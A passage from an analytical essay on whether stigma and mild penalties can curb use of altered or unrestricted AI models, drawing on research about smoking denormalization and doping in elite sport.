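The discussion so far has treated condemnation as almost automatic, with people thinking less of users whenever they see them. In practice, somebody has to decide to refuse a contract, report a colleague or end a friendship. *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (Kahan 2000) examines what happens when officials have to make such decisions about acts that many people regard as normal, including drunk driving, domestic violence and date rape. When legislators raised the penalties sharply, police became less willing to arrest, prosecutors to charge and juries to convict. The public could see this reluctance, which confirmed the view that the act was not so bad.

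A mild penalty produces less resistance. Most officials want to do their duty, and they will usually enforce a law that requires them to condemn someone only a little more than they would have anyway. Their enforcement makes the act look worse to everyone else, so the next increase in the penalty no longer seems excessive. Kahan concludes that lawmakers who want to change a widespread norm should start with mild penalties and increase them as opinion changes.

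Suppose an employer tells managers to dismiss anyone who uses an unapproved AI tool. The managers use such tools themselves, and they act on one case in a hundred. If the rule required only a private warning, they might act on half. If staff consider dismissal 25 times as bad as a warning, the expected penalty is equivalent to a quarter of a warning under the harsh rule and half a warning under the mild one. The mild rule deters twice as much, and it doesn't teach everyone that managers ignore the rules.

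Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which people who obey a law will report those who break it, so offenders depend on meeting other offenders. Laws that strongly conflict with existing norms may backfire, while gradual tightening can change the norms. They also found that heavier fines reduce the number of offenders but make the remaining ones behave worse because, as their VoxEU summary explains, those who still break the law deal with one another and no longer have to adjust to moderate people.

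Some experimental evidence supports the use of mild penalties. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Tyran and Feld in which players could contribute to a common fund or let others pay. A penalty too small to make contributing worthwhile had no effect when the experimenters imposed it. When the players voted for the same penalty, contributions rose significantly, largely because each player expected the others to contribute. However, an experiment with small sums can't show that mild disapproval would grow into something stronger over several years.

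A mild sanction could also suggest that an act is trivial. Kahan's advice applies to acts that many people consider normal. Hardly anyone defends making sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren, so his advice is no reason to be lenient with people who do it.

### Five conditions

These arguments yield five conditions under which disapproval should reduce the use of an AI model, or of anything else. The formula multiplies agreement, visibility and weight, so even universal disapproval has no effect if nobody finds out about the use. A substitute works separately, by making it easier to abstain. A refuge can reverse the gap in approval, because some people think better of users than of those who abstain.

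Researchers should judge all five before they know how a campaign turned out. Otherwise they could explain any failure by saying people must not have cared enough about their reputation.

Agreement on what is wrong comes first because without it there is no gap. Most of the people whose opinion a user values must disapprove, and the user must know this. Sometimes they disapprove without the user knowing it. As Bénabou and Tirole report, Prentice and Miller found that students overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking, and Schroeder and Prentice later found that students who learned the truth reported drinking less. Such a correction is possible only if most peers really do disapprove. A campaign can't simply announce that they do, because it would say so whether or not it was true, and a sensible audience will discount the claim. A campaign that substantially cut use in a group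 that was evenly divided, and knew it, would be evidence against the need for agreement.

People who express disapproval must also agree on whether to condemn missing safeguards or only harmful uses. Otherwise, some may condemn a security tester for using an altered model while others do not.

If people refrain because they fear what others will think, a stigma campaign should reduce visible use, such as smoking in a restaurant, more than hidden use, such as taking a banned drug in a locked bathroom. If hidden use fell just as much, fear of others' disapproval could not explain the drop. People might instead have come to think the act is wrong, a possibility that Bénabou and Tirole allow for by treating self-respect as a reputation people have with themselves. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a measure of private use that doesn't rely on what users admit, such as sales,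 downloads or chemical tests.

Others' regard must also matter enough to the user to outweigh what they gain from the altered model. Rasmusen describes stigma as a fine on a person's future earnings, which even someone with no savings can pay. But the fine is small for people with few prospects, and it shrinks with each conviction because someone whose reputation is already bad has little left to lose. If this condition is right, a licensed therapist should give up an altered model sooner than an anonymous hobbyist with the same opinions and the same chance of discovery. If both gave it up at equal rates, the condition would be wrong. The legal article *Reconceiving the Internal and Social Enforcement Effects of Expressive Regulation* reports that almost all research on social norms predicts they will work poorly in very large groups and best among people who deal with one another regularly.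 A therapist's colleagues and clients fit that description much better than strangers on the internet do.

An acceptable substitute matters because people rarely use an unrestricted model just to break a norm; they want a murder scene, working code or a frank answer. If two groups face equal disapproval, the group with a good alternative should give up the condemned product faster. If it doesn't, the condition fails. Researchers also need a comparison group that has the substitute but faces no disapproval. In the illustration, a better substitute alone raised abstention from 40 percent to 70 percent, and a careless observer could have credited the whole rise to stigma.

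The last condition is that users cannot turn to people who approve. Suppose that, in the first illustration, half of the regard each person cares about comes from ordinary acquaintances, who find out about use one time in ten. The other half comes from an online group of enthusiasts, who always know, and who think as much better of users as the acquaintances think worse of them. Then 31 percent of people abstain, fewer than the 40 percent who would if nobody had an opinion about use. Users hide the model from people who would object and show it to people who admire it, as buyers on illegal online markets can do with one another. The condition would be wrong if people with easy access to an approving community gave up a condemned activity as readily as people without one.

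## Smoking: how disapproval cut use and what it hid

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4 percent in 1965 to 9.9 percent in 2024. Over the same period smoking lost its glamour and became faintly disgraceful, though it stayed legal for adults. Researchers have surveyed American attitudes to smoking since the early 1990s, and they can check what people say about their own habits against chemical tests and cancer records. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Even for smoking, it is hard to say how much of the decline came from disapproval, because taxes, smoking bans and medical news also discouraged people from smoking.

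### Denormalization and its targets

Denormalization is a deliberate effort to make a common behaviour seem abnormal and unacceptable. California was the first American state to build a tobacco programme around it. In 1988 its voters approved the programme and an extra tax of 25 cents on each pack of cigarettes. From about 1990 the programme tried to change what Californians in general thought of tobacco, instead of persuading smokers one by one to stop. Its organisers expected smokers to lose interest in smoking once the people around them found it less acceptable. The California Department of Public Health still gives changing social norms as the programme's goal.

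Much of the campaign was about the act of smoking, especially where people smoked. California introduced the world's first smoke-free bar law in the late 1990s. Before that, according to UC San Diego, the programme ran advertisements in which bar workers described their own experiences, and it approached bar owners and staff directly. A smoker could watch such an advertisement and decide to step outside next time without concluding that he was a bad person.

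The programme also attacked the tobacco companies. It publicised their marketing methods and worked against their shop advertising, their sponsorship deals and the appearance of cigarettes in films. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* (Sæbø and Lund, 2024) describes denormalization as an attempt to delegitimise the industry as well as smoking. Smokers can support this part of a campaign because it treats them as the companies' victims.

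Sæbø and Lund think the stigma on smokers themselves was probably unintended. Smoking bans sent smokers out to the pavement, where passers-by could see them. Evans-Polce, Castaldelli-Maia and colleagues (2015) point out in *The downside of tobacco control?* that some organisations refused to hire smokers and others charged them more for health insurance.

In *Smoking and the emergence of a stigmatized social status*, Stuber, Galea and Link (2008) surveyed 816 current and former smokers in New York City about the sources of smoking stigma. The stigma was related to the belief that smoking is the smoker's own fault, fear of second-hand smoke, disapproval from family and friends, and company policies against hiring smokers. California's advertisements about bars gave people more reason to fear second-hand smoke, so a campaign that condemned only the act of smoking could still stigmatize smokers.

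### Putting a price on disapproval

Economists had long estimated how much cigarette taxes reduce smoking. Alamar and Glantz (2006), in *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, wanted a comparable estimate for disapproval. They used survey answers about where smoking should be allowed to build an index of how unacceptable people found it. People who want more places to be smoke-free presumably find smoking less acceptable.

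Alamar and Glantz had to separate the effect of attitudes from the effect of price. People in California dislike smoking more than people in Kentucky do, but if cigarettes also cost more in California, a simple comparison of the two states can't show whether attitudes or prices explain a difference in smoking. They used regression, a statistical method that in effect compares people who face similar prices but have different attitudes, and people who have similar attitudes but face different prices.

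The two factors had similar elasticities, so a one percent rise in the index reduced consumption by about as much as a one percent rise in price. Their effects were independent. If a campaign brought the average American's views closer to those of Californians, they estimated, cigarette consumption would fall by 15 percent. A tax increase of $1.17 a pack, more than four times the 25 cents that Californians had voted for, would have the same effect.

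The index measures which restrictions on smoking people support, and someone can want smoke-free restaurants without thinking less of smokers. The result is therefore better evidence about disapproval of smoking than about stigma attached to smokers.

Smoking rates can also affect the index. Non-smokers give up nothing when a restaurant bans smoking, so a state where many people have quit for other reasons, such as fear of cancer, will probably score higher. The same doubt applies to a much larger study that UC San Diego researchers published in June 2026. They used answers from 1.5 million people between 1992 and 2022 to build a scale of willingness to restrict smoking, and found lower smoking rates in states with stronger support for restrictions. This correlation would appear whether attitudes changed smoking or smoking changed attitudes.

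### Taxes, bans and news

Governments tend to tax smoking when voters dislike it. In *Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (2006), DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that states taxed cigarettes similarly from 1921 to 1952, whether or not they grew tobacco. Once the public became aware of the danger to health, the states that didn't grow tobacco were much more likely to raise their taxes. Residents' opinions may explain both a state's high taxes and its low rate of youth smoking.

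To test this, DeCicca and colleagues combined 616,796 people's answers to nine questions about smoking into a score for each state. Kentucky had the lowest score in every round of the survey, and Utah, with its large Mormon population, had the highest. They then looked at the smoking habits of a national sample of young people in 1992, when most were about to leave high school, and again in 2000.

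In estimates that left out the scores for state attitudes toward smoking, a 10 percent higher price went with roughly 5 to 7.5 percent fewer young smokers, much as earlier studies had found. With the scores included, the effect of price shrank almost to nothing and was no longer statistically significant. Attitudes had a large effect. The change in opinion during the 1990s went with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points in the share of young people who smoked. Replacing California's attitudes with Kentucky's would raise that share by about 12 points, in a sample where 23 percent smoked.

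Price still affected how many cigarettes young adult smokers smoked in 2000. This may partly explain why Alamar and Glantz, who studied total consumption, found that both price and attitudes mattered. DeCicca and colleagues also studied when young people started smoking, using a method that accounts for permanent differences between states, such as Utah's religion, and found a similar pattern. But they warn that they may not have isolated the causal effect of attitudes.

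Rees-Jones and Rozema (2019), in *Price Isn't Everything*, found that media coverage, lobbying, restrictions on where people can smoke and anti-smoking spending all increase around the time a state changes its cigarette tax. A later version of the paper, which examines smoking by pregnant women, shows that a researcher who ignored these factors would significantly overestimate the tax's effect. Estimates of the effect of disapproval can go wrong in the same way. Bans and health warnings change opinions, but they also make smoking less convenient and more frightening, so people might quit for either reason without caring what others think.

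Alamar and Glantz's figure could also be too low. Disapproval makes it easier for politicians to pass taxes and bans, and an estimate that holds price constant leaves out any reduction in smoking caused by taxes that disapproval helped pass.

*The quarter that changed the world*, by Roeseler and Burns, reports that adult smoking in California fell from 22.7 percent in 1988 to 13.8 percent in 2007, and that consumption per adult fell by more than 60 percent. Roeseler worked for the state's anti-smoking programme, so she had an interest in its success. The paper concludes that changing social norms is effective, but that the results depended on the whole programme, and it doesn't claim to separate the effects of the programme's parts.

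Smoking also fell in states that did much less. Among people aged 18 to 24, it declined substantially in all of the 24 most populous states between 2000 and 2019. By 2019 it was as common in the third of those states with the highest tobacco prices and tobacco-control spending as in the third with the lowest. National campaigns may have made up for weaker state efforts, and attitudes can spread between states. But the convergence suggests that a state campaign was not essential, at least for young people by 2019.

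The timing also doesn't fit a simple story in which disapproval reduces smoking. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* reports survey results from daily smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The share who agreed that society disapproved of smoking rose from 82.9 percent in 2002 to 86.9 percent in 2006–2007, then fell to 78.3 percent by 2013–2015. American smoking rates kept falling during those years. One possible explanation is that the smokers who felt the most disapproval had already quit, so they were no longer in the group surveyed. Another is that something else was causing much of the decline by then.

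Disapproval probably reduced smoking, since attitudes predict who smokes even after researchers control for price and lasting differences between states. The 15 percent estimate is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect, but it could be much too high or much too low.

### When smokers turn the stigma on themselves

Self-stigma is stigma that people apply to themselves. Evans-Polce and colleagues borrowed a four-step model of it from research on mental illness. In this model, a smoker becomes aware that others think smokers are weak or dirty, agrees to some extent, applies the judgement to herself, and is harmed by it, for instance by losing confidence that she can quit.

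A review of 30 studies, 18 of which relied on interviews or similar methods rather than statistics, found that nearly all the smokers knew about the stigma. In one American survey, between 30 and 40 percent of smokers felt strong disapproval from their family or society, and 27 percent thought people treated them differently because they smoked. Smokers in several of the interview studies used words such as "leper", "low-life" and "pathetic" about their own smoking, and some said the shame had grown after they tried to quit and failed.

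Four studies found only helpful consequences, such as quitting, a lower risk of relapse or a stronger intention to stop. Four found only harmful ones, such as relapse, isolation or more resistance to quitting. Five found both, and five found no significant effect.

These counts don't show that the helpful and harmful effects cancel out. The review doesn't add up how many people quit or relapsed, and the studies were too different for their results to be combined. Evans-Polce and colleagues note that their search terms, which included "shame" and "guilt", may have favoured studies of harm. Many of the studies also didn't distinguish self-stigma from stigma in general. The review does show that shame fails too often for anyone to assume it will make smokers quit.

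Evans-Polce and colleagues describe four ways in which smokers may respond:

- They accept the judgement and quit to escape it, which is what health officials hope for.
- They accept it, lose confidence and fail to quit.
- They ignore it and carry on.
- They get angry, carry on, and may even feel better about smoking than before.

Some smokers also accept the stereotype but apply it to other people, such as heavier smokers or those who smoke around children. People in one quitting programme thought they had little in common with the "typical smoker", and their opinion of that person got worse during the programme whether or not they managed to quit. A smoker who thinks this way can agree with an anti-smoking campaign and feel no pressure to change. Someone who uses an altered AI model to write fiction could likewise think the disapproval is meant for people who use one to write malicious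 software.

*Smoking-related stigma* (2018) followed smokers between 2008 and 2012, with a main sample of 3,896 people in Mexico and 1,525 in Uruguay. In Uruguay, smokers who perceived more stigma were more likely to try to quit. In Mexico, those who perceived more stigma were less likely to succeed. Stigma may prompt attempts to quit and then undermine them, but neither country's smokers showed both effects. The Mexican result could also arise because heavily addicted smokers attract the most criticism and find it hardest to stop.

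Other research is more favourable. *The stigmatization dilemma in public health policy* describes a study in which smokers who perceived strong norms against smoking were more likely to try to quit and to succeed. However, a smoker can believe that her friends want her to stop without believing that they look down on her.

A few experiments have tested stigma directly. *The effect of identity-related interventions on physical activity- and smoking-related identities*, a review published in February 2026, covers two in which researchers reminded some smokers of the stigma on smoking. In one, the reminder increased the intention to quit only among people for whom being a smoker was a small part of their identity. In the other, which compared 194 American smokers, the reminder did not significantly change that intention. It did make people feel more threatened, which was associated with more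 interest in tools for quitting. The reviewers rated both experiments low for quality. If the first result holds up, stigma works best on the people least attached to a habit, who might have been the easiest to persuade anyway.

*Resistance to anti-smoking messages related to the higher smoking stigma* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of message in Korea, where people judge women who smoke more harshly than men. It randomly assigned 60 male and 60 female smokers, aged 19 to 35, to watch video clips about either the physical damage from smoking or the shame of being a smoker. The women who saw the clips about shame did not become more willing to quit. Ha and colleagues take this as evidence against stigmatising the person instead of the behaviour. But the clips about physical damage left out other people's opinions, so the experiment compared shame with fear of illness and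 can't show how disapproval of the act alone would have worked. It also measured intentions straight after the clips, and many people who intend to quit never do.

### What smokers hide

In 2005 a telephone survey in New York City asked 835 smokers whether they had ever kept their smoking secret from a doctor or other health care provider. About 8 percent said yes. The odds were 2.83 times as high among smokers who felt most looked down on as among those who felt it least. If 4 in 100 of those who felt it least had hidden their smoking, about 11 in 100 of those who felt it most would have. Only 63 people admitted hiding it, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.14 to 7.01. The 8 percent is probably too low, since people who lie to their doctor may also lie to a telephone interviewer.

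Shame also keeps smokers away from people who could help them. In *I'm not strong enough; I'm not good enough*, an interview study of poorer smokers, participants described the shame of admitting to a telephone counsellor that they were smoking. McFadden, Harrison and colleagues (2026) asked Australians about lung cancer screening in *As for stigma?*, and one said they would not tell a next-door neighbour that they were going. *Perceptions of Smoking Stigma Among African Americans* (Crittendon, Brecher and colleagues, 2024) starts from researchers' belief that stigma is a main barrier to smokers seeking care. Similarly, a user ashamed of using an altered AI model has a reason not to report a dangerous answer or ask a colleague whether the model's code is safe to run.

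Other smokers admit to smoking but don't call themselves smokers. Leas, Zablocki and colleagues, in *Smokers who report smoking but do not consider themselves smokers*, studied 1,698 Californians who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and at least one in the previous month. Of these, 12.3 percent said they didn't consider themselves smokers, which amounts to nearly 400,000 people in the state in 2011. This group was much more likely than the rest to smoke only on some days and to think they weren't addicted.

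Leas and colleagues suggest that stigma discourages people who smoke from calling themselves smokers. That is plausible, but a survey taken once can't prove it, and some people who smoke two cigarettes at a party would reject the label even if nobody objected to smoking. Whatever the reason, a campaign addressed to "smokers" will miss these people, and so will a doctor who only asks patients whether they are smokers.

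For most groups, the evidence suggests that concealment on this scale did not exaggerate the recorded decline in smoking. DeCicca and colleagues cite a review of studies that checked people's answers against chemical tests. Smokers understated how much they smoked but were much more accurate about whether they smoked at all. Lung cancer rates, which don't depend on survey answers, also fell nearly four times as fast in California as in the rest of the country between 1988 and 2004, according to Roeseler and Burns. Some of that improvement must have come from people who quit before the campaign, because lung cancer takes decades to develop.

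Korean women are an exception. Ha and colleagues report that significantly fewer of them say they smoke than chemical tests identify as smokers. Surveys are thus least reliable where the stigma is strongest, and a researcher who relied on them there would overestimate how much stigma had reduced smoking. Surveys about the use of unrestricted AI models would have the same problem, and no chemical test could correct them.

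### Smoking and the five conditions

People agreed on what was wrong with smoking largely because it harmed bystanders. A person who thinks that adults may ruin their own lungs can still object to smoke in a hospital or a playground, the two places where Americans in the UC San Diego study most strongly supported restrictions. Agreement was wide but never complete. In Norway in 2011 and 2013, Sæbø and Lund found that 59.1 percent of people agreed, at least partly, that most people think less of a person who smokes. Women, younger people and people of higher social status were more likely to agree. An unrestricted model running on somebody's laptop doesn't affect anyone else in the room, so campaigners would have to persuade people to object to harms that happen elsewhere and that most users never cause.

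Smoking met the visibility condition better than almost any other habit. People can see smoke across a street and smell it on a coat hours later. Bans made smokers even more visible by moving them outdoors. Even so, some smoking moved out of sight. In *A qualitative exploration of young adult smokers' responses to novel tobacco warnings*, a 23-year-old man said he smoked only at his house because smoking in public was "kind of embarrassing".

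Tobacco that people chew or suck is easier to hide than cigarettes. *Smokeless Tobacco Initiation, Use, and Cessation in South Asia* draws on interviews with users, many of whom had been scolded by relatives or work supervisors. Some responded to disapproval and requests to quit by hiding their use. Three quarters had tried to stop, but most attempts didn't last long. The interviews can't show how many other people quit for good because of the disapproval.

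Smokers also cared what other people thought, because most spend their days among relatives and colleagues who can smell the smoke, but nicotine addiction made it hard to quit. Health professionals who smoke offer a rough test of the previous section's prediction about the therapist, since their work makes the habit especially awkward. *Factors associated with cessation of smoking in health professionals*, a review of the research on them, found that awareness that smoking had become less acceptable did not consistently predict a successful attempt to quit. The studies compared health professionals with one another rather than with other smokers, so this finding neither contradicts nor supports the prediction. Nobody needs an altered AI model the way a smoker needs nicotine, which is a reason to expect disapproval to work better on AI wherever people can see the use.

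Smokers could switch to nicotine patches, gum and, from about 2010, electronic cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into vapour without burning tobacco. Part of the appeal of e-cigarettes is social. In *Multidimensional analysis of conventional and electronic cigarette consumption among students*, published in January 2026, students who had switched to e-cigarettes or used both products cared more about what is acceptable in public places than students who smoked only ordinary cigarettes. Disapproval of smoking can therefore move people to a product that attracts less disapproval without ending their use of nicotine.

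The stigma may also follow them. For *E-cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*, Lucherini, Rooke and Amos (2018) interviewed 72 people aged 16 to 24, mostly from poor areas of Scotland. All but 12 had tried e-cigarettes, but only 14 currently used them. Some mentioned the cost, and they disagreed about whether it was good that vaping resembled smoking. The paper also cites evidence from England that attempts to quit smoking succeeded more often as e-cigarettes spread, though it is unclear whether e-cigarettes were the cause. If they were, some of the decline in smoking since 2010 would have happened without any increase in disapproval.

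*Trends in Social Norms Toward Cigarette Smoking and E-cigarette Use* (Vu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans aged 12 to 17 saw cigarettes as less and less normal between 2015 and 2021, while their views of e-cigarettes varied more. In UC San Diego's *Young Adults Drive Historic Decline in Smoking*, the public health researcher John Pierce warns that the tobacco industry appears to have recruited a new generation of teenagers through e-cigarettes. An acceptable alternative to cigarettes can help smokers quit, but it can also introduce people who have never smoked to nicotine.

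Smoking only partly met the last condition, that people have no refuge from disapproval. Someone surrounded by non-smokers has few places to go for approval, but smoking has become concentrated in communities where it is still ordinary. By 2022 the US rate was 9.4 percent, yet *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections* puts it at 1.4 percent in Hawaii and 16.0 percent in Iowa. Lucherini and colleagues report that 35 percent of adults in the most deprived areas of Scotland smoked, compared with 11 percent in the least deprived. Poverty and stress account for some of that difference, but several of the young non-smokers they interviewed spoke of "battles" to stay that way because almost everyone they knew smoked. The ban on smoking indoors also created a small refuge, as some young adults in Britain came to enjoy going outside together and made friends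 with other smokers there.

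## Doping: strong disapproval with weak detection

Doping is the use of drugs or methods that a sport forbids, usually to go faster, lift more or recover sooner. Exposure can end an athlete's career and follow them for life, so doping carries a heavier stigma than smoking. It is also much harder to notice, because spectators can't tell that a runner injected a hormone last month. If disapproval works mainly on people who expect others to find out, we would expect many athletes to dread the disgrace of doping and a fair number to dope anyway.

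### What athletes say would stop them

*Athletes' perceptions of anti-doping sanctions* (Overbye, Knudsen and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 645 Danish elite athletes from 40 sports. In it, 78 percent said that a ban from sport was a deterrent, and 77 percent said that social sanctions were a greater one. The share who said this about social sanctions was similar for men and women, for older and younger athletes, and for those who had and hadn't taken a doping test. Just over half also said that sanctions they would impose on themselves were a greater deterrent than a ban. Only 4 percent thought that none of these would deter them.

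The athletes judged how bad exposure would be, not how likely it was. In terms of the earlier formula, their answers reflect a heavy weight on other people's regard but leave out visibility. The two sanctions are also hard to separate, because most people learn of an athlete's doping through the ban. Finally, 57 percent of the athletes who received the questionnaire didn't return it. Those who doped had the most reason to ignore it, and any who replied had a reason to give the respectable answer.

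For *To dope or not to dope*, Overbye, Knudsen and Pfister (2013) had also asked the same 645 athletes to imagine deciding whether to dope. There, the fear of social sanctions was slightly weaker than the fear of formal punishment, so which fear is stronger probably depends on how the question is worded. Among the strongest incentives to dope were a low risk of getting caught and a threat to the athlete's career. Athletes who dread disgrace may therefore still dope if their place on the team is in danger and they don't expect the tests to catch them.

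### Asking about doping without learning who dopes

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees several hundred thousand blood and urine tests a year, of which 1 to 2 percent are positive. To find out how many dopers the tests miss, a team working for WADA surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used a method that hides each person's answer even from the researchers:

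1. The athlete thinks of someone whose birthday they know and tells nobody who it is.
2. If the birthday falls between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answers a harmless question, whether that person was born between January and June.
3. If it falls on any later day, the athlete answers whether they have knowingly broken the doping rules in the past 12 months.
4. The athlete taps "yes" or "no" on a tablet, which doesn't record which question they answered.

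Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 550 tap "yes". About a third of the athletes, 400, should have had the birthday question, and about half of those, 200, should have said yes. The other 350 yeses must have come from the 800 athletes who had the doping question, so about 44 percent of athletes doped. An official who saw one athlete's yes couldn't use it as proof, since about 200 of the 550 yeses were answers to the birthday question.

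These round numbers are close to the actual estimates, which were 43.6 percent at the World Championships and 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. Some athletes answered so quickly that they may not have read the questions. When Ulrich and colleagues left out the fastest 30 percent or more, the estimates fell to at least 30 percent and 45 percent, which they treat as lower bounds. They argue that most other errors, such as dopers lying, would make the estimates too low.

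### Later estimates

The second part of the 2011 survey produced much lower figures. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about their own doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) published the results. Petróczi had also co-written the first study. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same answers under different assumptions. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) used a third kind of evidence, blood samples from every athlete at the World Championships. It compared these with the values expected in clean athletes and in athletes taking small doses of EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells.

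| Evidence from 2011 | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% (2 of 440) | 3.6% (24 of 670) |
| Randomized response | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Randomized response, lower bound | 30% | 45% |
| Counting true statements, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting true statements, Ulrich and colleagues | 36.7% | 39.9% |
| Blood samples, endurance athletes only | 18% | No estimate |

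Petróczi and colleagues suspect that birthdays inflated the first estimates. Where governments don't record births precisely, officials often enter January 1. An athlete who thinks of someone with that birthday always gets the harmless question and always says yes. In the example above, if a tenth of the athletes did this, the true rate of doping would be 35 percent instead of 44. For the true rate to be 21 percent, more than a fifth would have to have done it. Africans and Asians together made up about 31 percent of the athletes at the World Championships, and many of them must have known an accurate birthday, so these birthdays can probably explain only part of the gap.

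The counting method also has problems. Petróczi and colleagues found signs that 32 percent of athletes at the World Championships hadn't followed the instructions. At the Pan-Arab Games, the method put the use of vitamins and other supplements at 8.6 percent, while other research on elite athletes finds about 70 percent. Ulrich and colleagues think athletes undercounted because they had to keep a running total in their heads. Their model of this undercounting fits the Pan-Arab answers better than Petróczi's model does, but it fits the World Championship answers worse, so the survey data can't settle the dispute.

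Blood samples don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they reveal only one type of doping. They suggest the true figure for the World Championships was probably at least a fifth. The Pan-Arab figure is much less certain.

By any of these estimates, the tests at the World Championships caught very few dopers. If 21.2 percent of the 440 tested athletes had doped that year, the tests caught two of about 93 dopers. Some of the rest may have stopped taking the drugs early enough to pass. At the Pan-Arab Games, the tests caught about a third of the dopers if the lowest estimate is right, but only one in 13 if 45 percent doped.

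More recent figures are lower. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used randomized response or similar methods. It estimates that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in studies covering several sports had doped in the past year, with a plausible range from 8.9 to 21.1 percent. Petróczi is also an author of this paper. Many of the studies didn't check whether respondents followed the instructions, and in those that did, an average of 29 percent of respondents hadn't followed them.

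*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) found that between 6.5 and 9.2 percent of American elite athletes reported doping in the past year when asked directly in 2020. Much of this was cannabis use around the time of a competition, and only 2.9 percent reported drugs or methods from the categories that athletes rarely use except to dope. By contrast, the US Anti-Doping Agency sanctioned about 1 percent of the athletes it tested in 2021. Direct questions probably miss some dopers.

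Doping is therefore several times as common as positive tests, but most athletes still don't dope. Conscience may be one reason, since many of the Danish athletes feared their own judgement more than a ban. Stigma could have helped form that conscience, but no study has compared these athletes with similar ones in a sport where doping carries no stigma.

The closest thing to a test of better detection came after 2011, when athletics adopted the biological passport, which tracks each athlete's blood values over time to reveal sudden changes. Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to fall. They estimated that 18 percent of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15 percent in 2013, a difference that could easily be chance. Two years may have been too short for athletes to learn how well the passport worked.

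### Why athletes who condemn doping may still dope

Two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 100. Each can dope or stay clean. A doped athlete always beats a clean one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Both think doping is wrong, and guilt lowers a doper's payoff by 10. A doper also has a 2 percent chance of being exposed and losing 1,000, mostly through disgrace and lost work, for an expected loss of 20. The table shows one athlete's expected payoffs, and the other's are identical.

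| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete stays clean** | 50 | 0 |
| **Athlete dopes** | 70 | 20 |

Doping raises an athlete's expected result from 50 to 70 if the rival stays clean, and from 0 to 20 if the rival dopes. Both therefore dope and get 20 each, instead of the 50 each would get if both stayed clean. They could sincerely condemn doping and vote for stricter tests, and still dope.

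Neither athlete will stop doping until the total penalty, including guilt, exceeds 50. That could happen if the chance of exposure rose above 4 percent, or if the loss from exposure more than doubled, which is hard to achieve when exposure already ruins a career. A campaign could also try to make dopers feel more than three times as guilty.

I made up the numbers, but the assumptions about the drug and the equally matched athletes are standard. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends them to contests with more athletes. If the prizes fall by equal steps from first place to last, and everyone faces the same expected penalty, either everybody dopes or nobody does. If the steps are unequal, some athletes may dope while others stay clean, which is closer to what the surveys find.

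In professional cycling, a clean rider risks losing a job as well as a race. Scientific American's *The Doping Game* gives an example in which a rider whose opponent is clean can expect $8.9 million from doping and $1 million from following the rules. In its reformed version of the sport, riders who dope have a 90 percent chance of getting caught, getting caught costs $5 million, and teams rarely drop clean riders for being too slow. The last change reduces what a rider gives up by staying clean, as a substitute would.

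This kind of pressure affects AI use only where people compete for the same reward and the condemned tool helps them win it. Two consultants bidding for a contract might both use an unapproved chatbot because each suspects the other of doing so, but a novelist using an altered model on a laptop doesn't face that pressure.

### Who kept quiet

For years, professional cyclists were more likely to punish riders for talking about doping than for doping. They called the rule *omertà*, after the Mafia's code of silence. The French rider Christophe Bassons wrote openly about doping during the 1999 Tour de France, and he left the race after other riders shunned him. In 2004 Lance Armstrong, who was leading the Tour, personally chased down a breakaway by Filippo Simeoni, an Italian who had testified against Armstrong's doctor. Whatever the public thought, a rider could do his job only with the approval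 of colleagues who had something to hide.

Outside disapproval wasn't enough to end riders' silence about doping, even after French customs officers found a carload of drugs belonging to the Festina team in 1998. For years, Armstrong cited his test results as evidence that he was clean. In 2010 Floyd Landis, who had lost his own Tour title for doping, accused Armstrong and other former teammates. Federal investigators then questioned riders, who could have gone to prison for lying to them. The US Anti-Doping Agency collected sworn testimony from 26 people, including 15 riders, and banned Armstrong for life in 2012. Several teammates who confessed and testified received six-month bans.

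Sports organisers can also have reasons to avoid finding dopers. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016), in *Nobody's Innocent*, model a sport in which athletes choose whether to dope, organisers whether to test seriously, and fans and sponsors whether to stay. In their example, catching a doper is worth 8 to the organisers if the fans stay and 4 if they leave. Not testing is worth 5 when athletes dope, because the fans never find out. So if fans would leave after a scandal, organisers don't test, and athletes dope. If fans would stay regardless, organisers sometimes test, and only a quarter of athletes dope.

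In this model, disapproval makes doping more common because it hurts whoever discovers the doping, which gives them a reason not to look. A website that lost customers every time it found a dangerous AI model among its files would have a similar reason. Buechel and colleagues show that a clean sport becomes possible if fans can see whether serious tests took place, even when every result is negative. But it also remains possible that everyone dopes.

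The 2011 survey took nearly six years to appear, while the researchers, WADA and the governing body of athletics negotiated over who had the authority to publish it. The researchers say that neither organisation restricted their analysis.

### The Enhanced Games

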